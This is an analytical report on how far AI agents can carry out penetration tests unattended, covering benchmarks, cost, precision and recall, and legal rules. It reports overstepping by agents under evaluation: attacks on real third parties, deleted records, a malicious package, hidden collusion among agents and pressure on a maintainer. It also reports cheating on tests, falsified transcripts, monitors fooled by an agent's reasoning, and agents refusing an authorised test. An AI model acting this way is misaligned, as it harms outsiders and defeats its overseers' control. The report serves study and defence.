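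Anthropic itself estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before approving the attack. By those figures, the person's review made up about 3% or 4% of the total time.

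The operators may have kept these approvals out of caution, so they do not prove that the AI needed them. But the AI's errors gave the operators a reason to check its work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anyone who tries a bad password will find that it fails, but a worthless document labelled as a secret can go unnoticed until a person reads it. Anthropic calls Claude's tendency to overstate and invent results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

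Critics object that outsiders can't check the account. It doesn't name the victims or include the technical traces, such as network addresses and identifiers of malicious files, that security companies usually publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group did, so any estimate of Claude's share of the total work is uncertain. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the volume and speed of requests, which show that software was sending them but not how much Claude was deciding. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model it recommends for defence.

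Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* accepts Anthropic's account and describes the campaign as the first publicly documented one of its kind. Irregular tests models for AI developers and offers no separate evidence about the intrusions, so its agreement adds little confirmation. The missing details are a serious gap, but they don't make the basic account implausible. Anthropic had direct access to the group's use of Claude, and it disclosed errors that made its own model look less capable.

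Even if every reported detail is correct, the campaign is weak evidence of how well AI can work against active defenders. Anthropic does not say whether the targets' security teams noticed the intrusions or tried to stop them. Most of the 30 targets have no confirmed breach, but good defences, the AI's mistakes, the operators' choices and Anthropic's account bans could all have contributed to that.

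### The defended ranges AISI plans

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons for moving from security puzzles to custom ranges with defensive tools. In April 2026, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, because it expected that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models. It also planned to track AI-run penetration testing on real systems.

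The Zero Energy range, whose results AISI published in December, did not yet include incident response. A range that does will be harder to score, because the result will depend on the defender as well as the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in AI defenders, because these defenders will improve along with the attackers and keep the test difficult. But if both sides improve together, an attacker's score could stay flat while its ability to break into an ordinary company rises. To measure that ability over time, evaluators would have to keep at least one defender unchanged and run each new attacking model against it. They would also need to penalize the defender for disrupting legitimate work, as Nyberg and colleagues did, or it could win by disconnecting the network.

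## Producing valid and complete findings on real systems

A penetration test is supposed to give the client a list of the real weaknesses within its scope, ranked so that staff know what to repair first. An agent that breaks into a network and outlasts its defenders has shown the client only one way in. A list of findings can omit real weaknesses, include false ones or rank a trivial flaw above a critical one. Results from attacks on a range don't measure any of these errors, because they record only how far the agent got.

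### Precision and recall

Recall measures omissions as the share of real weaknesses that the agent found. Precision measures false reports as the share of the agent's reports that are correct.

Suppose an application has 20 known weaknesses and an agent submits 15 reports. Nine describe different weaknesses on the list, three are reworded duplicates of reports among those nine, and three describe weaknesses that don't exist. Recall is 9/20, or 45%. Precision is 9/12, or 75%, if the duplicates are left out, and 9/15, or 60%, if they count as failures. A scorer who missed the duplication would count 12 discoveries and report 60% recall and 80% precision.

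An agent can raise its precision by reporting only what it has proved, and its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), where P is precision and R is recall. The score is low whenever either fraction is low, and here it is 56%, leaving out duplicates. F1 treats a missed weakness and a false report as equally bad, but few clients would agree, because a missed weakness may lead to a breach while a false report may take up an hour of someone's time. However, a few hundred false reports can make the true ones hard to find.

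Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a complete list of weaknesses, which nobody has for a live network. Researchers can check whether each reported weakness is real, but they can judge what a tester missed only by comparing its findings with those of other testers.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with human professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2026). The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, most of them Unix-based, and people were using them throughout the tests. The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also ran six existing agent set-ups and ARTEMIS, a harness they had built. All the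 professionals had an ordinary student's account, and ARTEMIS had similar access.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, with up to eight running at once. A separate triage component checks that each report is new and within scope, tries to reproduce the weakness, and rates its severity. Agents are bad at deciding when to stop, so ARTEMIS mostly takes that decision away from the model. If the supervisor decides it has finished while time remains, the harness summarises its progress and starts a new session.

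The researchers tested two versions. A1 used GPT-5 throughout. A2 used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and a supervisor that switched among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted, to match the time the professionals had.

| Tester | Rank of 15 | Reports | Valid findings | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
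| ARTEMIS A2, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS A1, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The other three set-ups found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, so their results don't measure their ability. An agent called Incalmo stalled during early exploration.

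The study's abstract mentions both a second-place finish and a cost of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions of the agent. A2 came second and cost $59 an hour. A1 cost $18 an hour and came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals. The researchers' figure of $60 an hour for a human tester is based on an average American salary and excludes whatever a testing company adds to it. At the agents' hourly rates, ten hours of A1 cost about $30 per valid finding and ten hours of A2 about $66. Those sums cover only the models' fees, not the time of a researcher watching every agent session, ready to stop it.

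The ranking uses a score that adds points for severity and technical difficulty. Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty on purpose, although ordinary testers are expected to report the easily exploited weaknesses first. A2's second place doesn't depend on that choice, because it also came second on severity points alone. It came third by number of valid findings, behind two professionals with 13 each.

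The harness made a large difference on this network. GPT-5 finished seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent. Codex marked its work as finished in under 20 minutes. A benchmark of security puzzles would not have predicted the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent, since GPT-5 solved 49% of the puzzles in ARTEMIS and 46% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

### What the testers missed and misreported

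The professionals together found 49 different weaknesses, but no individual found more than 13. Most of the professionals found the same two, while most of the other weaknesses were found by only one or two people. If the 49 were the complete list, the best professional's recall would be 27%, and A2's would be 18% even if all nine of its findings were on the list. The real figures must be lower, because all the testers missed an unknown number of other weaknesses. Finding every weakness is evidently difficult for people too, at least in ten hours on 8,000 machines.

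The professionals' reports were far more reliable. Of their 71 reports, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. Two of A2's 11 reports were wrong. Four of A1's were wrong and another was a duplicate. The triage component was meant to catch such errors. In one case, the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked. The server had sent it back to the login page, as anyone looking at a browser would have seen.

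The agents rated the severity of weaknesses about as accurately as the professionals did. In the study's full list of findings, the tester's severity rating matches the reviewers' final rating for 43 of the professionals' 69 valid findings, five of A2's nine and all six of A1's. When the professionals disagreed with the reviewers, they had usually rated the weakness too low. A2 rated it too high in three of its four disagreements, and also labelled its two false reports "high" and "critical".

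ARTEMIS's most serious omission came from its difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that a remote-control web page gave them command of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS works from a command line and struggled with the page. It looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. Working from the command line helped it elsewhere. Six professionals got into a server through its management page, but none got into an older server of the same kind, because modern browsers would not open its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server from the command line.

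To test whether ARTEMIS could have found the weaknesses it missed, the researchers gave A1 four of them, with five levels of hint and up to two hours per attempt. A1 found each weakness at least once, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it had trouble recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. The evidence is fairly thin, with 8 successes in 20 attempts and one attempt per weakness at each hint level. According to the results table, A1 found the remote-control page when told only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hints. Still, A1 succeeded in one of eight attempts at the two vaguest levels, and in the failures it often reported something minor on the right machine and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to investigate further after a first discovery.

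### The limits of the university study

The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. More time might favour people, who could pursue their leads further, or agents, which don't tire. The top-ranked professional had also studied the university's public systems before the timed work began.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study provides evidence about finding weaknesses but not about evading a security team. No agent went outside the agreed scope, but a researcher watched each session, so the study did not test unattended agents.

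Each version of ARTEMIS ran once, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples are too small for proper statistical tests. They also designed a second version of the harness after studying how the third-placed tester had approached the same network. If that version is the one that took second place, it benefited indirectly from a competitor's work.

All the models in the study date from 2025. Much stronger ones now exist, including the two that solved Zero Energy, so ARTEMIS's rank is a poor estimate of what an agent could do on the same network at the end of 2026, though the study's methods are less outdated.

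### Scoring reports against a list of known weaknesses

Many of the weaknesses in practice applications are already documented, which gives evaluators a list that real systems lack. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, May 2026) presents a protocol for scoring agents on practice applications. All but one of the researchers work for Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells an AI testing agent called Hackian. In *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World*, Conde (2026) explains that improvements on existing benchmarks often failed to carry over to the agent's work for clients.

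In the protocol, security researchers first write an entry for each known weakness. A vague entry will match any report about the same general kind of flaw, while a very specific one may not match a report from an agent that found the flaw by another route.

A language model then checks every report against every entry to decide whether they describe the same weakness. One report may match several entries, and several reports may match the same entry, so an algorithm pairs matching reports and entries one-to-one, making as many pairs as possible. Paired reports count as true findings. Reports that matched an entry but were not paired count as duplicates, and reports that matched nothing count as false positives. Entries without a paired report count as omissions.

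Some apparent false positives will be real weaknesses that nobody had listed. Experts therefore review unmatched reports from time to time, add the real weaknesses to the list and score every agent again. This makes precision fairer, but measured recall will still tend to be too high because the list leaves out weaknesses that no person or agent has found.

The researchers checked the matching step on 50 reports that experts had already sorted, half true and half false. The model they chose, GPT-5.4 Mini, got about one wrong, usually by calling a true finding a duplicate. Reports the experts could not agree on would be a harder test.

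### Half the weaknesses missed in a single run

Conde and colleagues applied the protocol to three web applications with 108 listed weaknesses in total. One was a practice banking application with 60 of these weaknesses, and the researchers removed its text saying it was deliberately vulnerable. Another was an XBOW capture-the-flag puzzle with a single flag. They listed 20 weaknesses in it, most of which would not count toward a score based on the flag.

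They ran Claude Code and two open-source testing agents, PentAGI and Strix, three times each, and used four different models with the open-source agents. No set-up came close to finding everything in one run. The table shows the four best set-ups by F1 score. Its figures are averages per run, calculated from Claude Code's published precision of 81.24% and the published differences between the set-ups.

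| Agent and model | Precision | Recall | Listed weaknesses found, of 108 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% | 49 | 11 |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 47 | 20 |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% | 32 | 7 |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% | 28 | 1 |

The best agent depends on whether anyone can check its reports. A company with a security team that can check 60 reports would learn the most from Claude Code, which was also among the quickest and cheapest. A company with nobody to check them might prefer Strix, whose reports were almost all true but missed about three-quarters of the weaknesses. An unattended test is closer to the second case, because nobody removes the false reports before the client sees them.

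Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* reports that, on one of the applications, Claude Code's false positives began to accumulate in the second half of each run. In at least one of those runs, its true findings were levelling off at the same time. An agent told to keep looking may start to report whatever it can once real weaknesses become hard to find, so simply forbidding it to stop early could make its report worse.

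### Pooling several runs

An agent behaves differently on each run, so a client could run it several times and combine the reports. In the earlier example, an agent found 9 of 20 weaknesses and made three false reports. If a second run also found nine, four of them new, and made three more false reports, the combined list would have 13 real weaknesses and six false ones. Recall would rise from 45% to 65%, precision would fall from 75% to 68%, and F1 would rise from 56% to 67%. If the second run instead found the same nine weaknesses as the first, it would add only three false reports, and F1 would fall to 51%.

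Conde and colleagues observed both patterns with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall while its precision stayed comparatively high. Combining PentAGI's runs markedly lowered its precision, and on two of the applications its combined F1 score was below its single-run average. Ethiack reports that 75% of PentAGI's true findings appeared in all three runs on one target, while Strix's runs overlapped far less.

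The scoring method somewhat exaggerates PentAGI's problem. Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, the documentation for the software, explains that pooling simply combines all the reports. The matching step then sets aside repeated true findings as duplicates, but a false report that appears in all three runs counts three times, even though a person could dismiss all three at once.

Newer models do much better. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, published about a month after the company's July articles, reports that Claude Opus 5 running in Hackian reached about 95% precision and an F1 score of about 80%, which implies a recall of nearly 70%. Pooling three runs raised F1 to about 90%. If pooling did not raise precision, the combined reports covered at least 85% of the listed weaknesses.

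Those results are not directly comparable with the table, because Ethiack had updated the list and used its own harness. The harness alone improved results, since with Sonnet 4.6, Hackian's F1 score was 12 points higher than Claude Code's. Ethiack acknowledges in *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* that readers should distrust a company whose agent wins on its own benchmark, and it has published the targets and lists so that others can repeat the test. Because they are public, the weaknesses may be in models' training data. The targets are also single web applications with no company network behind them. Even so, an agent that finds most of a long list of weaknesses with few false reports is much closer to what a client needs than anything in the May results.

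The comparison of models also fits the evidence that planning limits agents. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, came last when it worked alone, mainly because it missed many weaknesses. When Claude Opus 5 made the plans and GPT-5.6 Terra carried them out, the pair performed nearly as well as Opus 5 alone, at roughly half the cost.

### Guided and broad tasks

All of Ethiack's agents started with the address of one application. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, describes what happened when agents had to choose among several targets. The two firms built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident and a flag that could be retrieved by exploiting the flaw. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

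All three models solved the same nine of the ten challenges when given one website at a time. Most of these challenges cost less than a dollar per success, and none cost more than ten dollars. The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the websites and asked them to find weaknesses across it. The agents found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site testing superficial problems, whereas a human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

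The broad task still had flags, so this drop measures the effect of a wider scope, not of removing the flags. Wiz Research and Irregular report, without giving figures, that when no flags marked success, agents produced more false positives, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling meaningful access from noise. This is plausible because a flag shows that the attack worked and that the result matters, both of which a tester otherwise has to judge. It also agrees with the false reports from ARTEMIS, which had no flags to find.

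The researchers also tried an agent on a real incident, in which an intruder had got into a customer's cloud server by an unknown route. They gave it three locations on the server that an earlier search had turned up. The agent spent about an hour and 500 actions attacking them and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider search and found the exposed page in about five minutes. The investigator had watched the agent fail and so knew where not to look, but the agent never checked whether its starting list was complete. An unattended agent would need to do this, because a client's description of its own network may also be incomplete. The models date from 2025, and the researchers expect better tools and task tracking to reduce the problem.

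### A five-step weakness in AISI's own cloud

In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a search of a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy, which is used for trying out changes, had the same defences as the working platform but no real data or users. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. Over two weeks, its teams tried three approaches with several models.

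In the first approach, a coding agent read the platform's source code and listed possible weaknesses. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many of the weaknesses were less serious than their labels indicated or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises that AISI had deliberately accepted, and other parts of the code already protected against some of the rest. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this approach used the most human time overall.

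In the second approach, an agent worked on its own in the live staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both approaches uncovered a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

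The contrast between the first two approaches supports what Wiz Research and Irregular observed about flags. The agent in the staging copy could test a suspected flaw by trying to reach the forbidden data, but the agent reading code had no way to confirm what it suspected. Clients could set more such tests for an unattended agent by naming data that no ordinary account should be able to open. This would improve precision more than recall, because the agent would look mainly for routes to the data the client had thought to name.

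A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one correctly identified some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other credentials.

### Work that people still did

A larger pilot shows how much work can remain after an agent lists its findings. In the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026), teams from nine British public bodies spent a month using AI models to search their publicly available code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. That price covers only the search, and some of the weaknesses were already known or offset by other protections. The teams also reviewed only code and did not test running networks.

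One team passed each finding through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. A person still checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false positives. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them, so a badly chosen scope wasted both tokens and reviewers' time. People also decided what to repair first and fitted the repairs into each department's existing process.

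The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team divided the work. Ethiack found large differences between models, but its agents had to plan a whole test. In the government pilot, people had already broken the job into small, tightly defined pieces, which left less planning for the model to get wrong. That human work would have to be automated, or at least prepared in advance, before a test could run unattended.

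Better models should take over much of the checking, as the rise in precision between Ethiack's two sets of results suggests. But judging a finding's importance also depends on facts that may not be written down anywhere an agent can read, such as which risks the client has accepted and which systems it cannot do without. AISI's engineers could dismiss some of the "critical" reports because they remembered making the decisions behind them. An agent would need the same information before the test began.

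## Staying within authorised limits and answering for the result

Before a test begins, an agent also needs to know which systems the client has authorised it to attack. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, including Britain, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A penetration tester may type the same commands as an intruder, and they are lawful only because the client has agreed to them within a set scope. The client's permission does not cover anything the tester does outside that scope, however useful the findings are.

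A client can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. Company networks connect to suppliers and cloud services, so an attack chain that starts inside the scope can lead out of it. For example, a password found on the client's server might also open an account at a supplier. A competent tester would report the password without using it there, but an agent that has learned to get as far as it can may use it.

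An agent can be very good at breaking in and still unfit to work unattended. An agent that tries every route does no harm on a sealed range, but on a live network the same persistence can lead it to someone else's machines. The agents that Lin and colleagues supervised on a university network stayed within scope. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under evaluation had attacked outsiders who had not consented.

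An agent may misread the scope, wrongly believe that a real target is simulated, or understand a rule and break it. The difference matters because clearer instructions might prevent a misreading but won't stop an agent that ignores them.

### Misreading the scope

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Every run was a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

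Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the seven runs. It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the systems were within reach. It almost never questioned this assumption.

Anthropic later restarted the model from points within these runs, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often, so a written scope, which any proper penetration test has, would probably have helped. But no scope document settles every case, since two companies may share a server or a client may forget that it has sold a website. A human tester who is unsure can phone the client, but an agent that must work without human correction can only leave the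 system alone and say so in its report. To do that, it must first recognise that the system might be out of scope.

### Believing that the target is simulated

In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

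Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed it to continue. If so, its belief that the internet was not real was partly an excuse, and mistaken and disobedient agents are less distinct than they seem.

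An unreleased research model behaved somewhat better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into third parties' accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's replays it kept going, so the fact that it stopped may have been luck. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely.

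Unlike in these runs, a client would tell the agent that the target is real. That should make this mistake rarer but may not eliminate it, since Mythos 5 discounted good evidence and might also discount a sentence in its instructions.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% is hard to interpret. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Many of those transcripts didn't involve hacking, so a client can't use the search to estimate how often an agent would exceed its authorised limits during a penetration test.

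### Breaking a known rule

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents knowingly leaving their scope. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

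METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it points out every omission that is important to its conclusions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts containing the unedited reasoning of the agents under investigation are strong evidence that at least some of them were aware of what they were doing.

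The agents reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practice still determines how such incidents end. Better isolation would presumably have prevented this breach. But an agent doing a penetration test has to be connected to real systems, so a client can't isolate it as completely as a laboratory can.

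Smaller violations are common. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested took prohibited shortcuts in some runs of security puzzles, unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for the five models from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for shortcuts may have missed some.

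If an agent broke a rule in 10% of its tests, a company that ran 20 tests would have an 88% chance of at least one violation. This overstates the chance of a violation that would bother a client, because some shortcuts, such as searching the internet for a solution, only break the rules of a puzzle. Clients would object to others, such as attacks on machines that were not the target.

Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and AISI thinks they depend largely on how developers train a model. Greater capability alone therefore shouldn't be expected to solve the problem and could make each violation more damaging. Clearer rules may not be enough either, because in some runs a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it.

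### When no permitted route exists

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a machine used for testing. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
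|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

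It is hard to tell whether these agents misunderstood the situation or ignored a rule. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't yet say when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Tasks that are impossible, or that seem so to the agent, are a recurring contributing factor in these incidents. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the range had no solution within its scope. Many of the OpenAI agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. In the most extreme case in AISI's study of shortcuts, a model with an unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the range properly.

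This is a serious problem for unattended testing, because a well-secured network may also offer no way in within the authorised scope. An agent that can't accept that result is most likely to exceed its limits when the client has secured its network well. Evaluators can test for this behaviour directly, and Anthropic has added a puzzle with no permitted solution to its pre-release model checks.

### Enforcing limits from outside the model

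If a model can't be relied on to stay within its scope, other software can enforce part of that scope. In the autonomous version of PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues tested, the model proposes each action and ordinary code controls the scope. AISI is adding finer network controls to its ranges, together with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It had relied on general security monitoring. Its staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

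Monitors that rely on a model's own account of its actions are weaker. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. In AISI's study, models that had taken a shortcut described it as wrong less than half the time when asked. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote down no reasoning for 87% of its shortcuts.

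Even the record of an agent's actions may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they expected a grader to read them. This matters to a client because a penetration test report has to account for what the testers did. The NCSC, for example, requires CHECK reports to explain any change to the test's boundaries during testing. For an unattended agent, that explanation would have to come from logs the agent cannot alter.

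Software can easily check an address against a list, but a rule that recognises when a permitted action on a permitted machine will cause damage is much harder to write.

### Harm in industrial systems

Damage of that kind is most serious where computers control physical equipment, as in water treatment plants, factories and power stations. Engineers designed many industrial controllers to exchange a few predictable messages with trusted machines, so a scan that wouldn't affect an office server can make a controller stop responding. Changing a single stored number may change how much of a chemical goes into the water. Restoring data from a backup can't undo physical damage such as a chemical spill.

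In a Stanford student project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho tried to measure this risk. Four models each spent up to 30 minutes testing a simulated water treatment plant and up to 30 minutes testing a business website. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether the target still worked for a normal user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe.

| Model | Weaknesses found at the plant, of 10 | Checks passed at the plant | Unsafe changes |
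|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Claude Haiku would have scored far ahead of the others on findings alone, even though it left the plant unsafe or out of action for most of the test. Its low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean it made many mistakes, because one bad change early on could make every later check fail. The other three models kept the plant running, but they found so little that it is hard to give them credit for caution.

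On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 weaknesses without interrupting the service, but it retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A careful tester would have looked at only one or two records to show that they could be accessed.

Each model attempted each target only once, and all four models were small or old by the end of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best agents would behave. But they show why evaluators need to score harm separately from success. Until such scores exist for stronger models, a plant's owner has good reason to keep live controllers out of an agent's scope and let it attack a replica instead.

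### What three sets of rules require of testers

An agent that never left its scope or broke anything would still be subject to rules about who may conduct a test, and those rules vary widely.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is the loosest of the three and applies to organisations that handle card payments. WithPCI reprints the standard's clauses on tests from inside a network (*11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*) and from outside (*11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*).

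The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team exercises on live systems. Testers must be "of the highest suitability and reputability", according to the article of the act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the detailed requirements.

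Britain's CHECK scheme is for central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure, as the NCSC explains.

| Rules | What they require of the testers |
|---|---|
| PCI DSS | A qualified member of staff or outside company, organisationally independent; no need to be one of the council's approved assessors or scanning companies |
| DORA, for external testers | A manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each; five references; insurance against misconduct and negligence |
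| CHECK | Only registered people, each with a professional title and security clearance; a named leader who signs off the report |

PCI DSS leaves the most room for an agent. Its clause on internal tests refers to a "qualified internal resource", and neither that clause nor the one on external tests mentions years of experience or a particular certificate. A company that sells AI-run tests could plausibly be the "qualified external third party", but it would still have to satisfy the assessor who checks compliance. According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing – What’s New in the PCI DSS v4.0*, assessors ask about a tester's certifications, experience, methods and tools, then try to judge how well the tester understands the work. An agent could answer such questions fluently, but that would not prove much, so an assessor would probably look to the people responsible for the agent.

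DORA is harder to reconcile with an unattended agent. A model doesn't have the required five years of experience, and counting the experience of the people who built it would be a strained reading of the text. The supervising authority also takes part in every phase, and the regulation calls for weekly meetings during the attack. Even if agents did all the hacking, people would still review and redirect the test, so it would not be fully autonomous. The regulation allows for at least 12 weeks of active testing, so an agent's ability to take over a network in 15 hours is less of an advantage than it would be elsewhere.

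An agent can't be a member of a CHECK test team because software can't hold a security clearance. CREST, an industry body for security testers, adds that team members must hold a current technical certificate as well as their title. But CHECK doesn't limit how much of the work the team's tools do. The testing company must describe its planned tools to the client and discuss any additional ones before using them. A registered leader could therefore direct an agent that does most of the testing, provided the client knows about it. To keep the client informed, the leader would have to know at all times which tests the agent was running.

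Another CHECK rule, which bars testers from taking sensitive data off the client's network unless it is going into the report, could cause more practical trouble. If an agent's model runs on its developer's computers, the agent sends everything it reads there, including any personal records. Complying might mean running a model on the client's machines, which would rule out the strongest models unless their developers agreed to install them there.

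### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Suppose an agent deletes another company's records during a client's test, as Opus 4.7 did. Software can't pay compensation, hold insurance or appear in court, so that company would have to claim against the testing company, the client or the model's developer. Those three can divide the cost by contract, but the injured company isn't a party to their contracts.

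Existing rules assign responsibility for the result to somebody in advance. Under CHECK, that person is the team leader. Under DORA, testers must be insured and must provide an independent audit of how they manage the risks, including how the client would be compensated.

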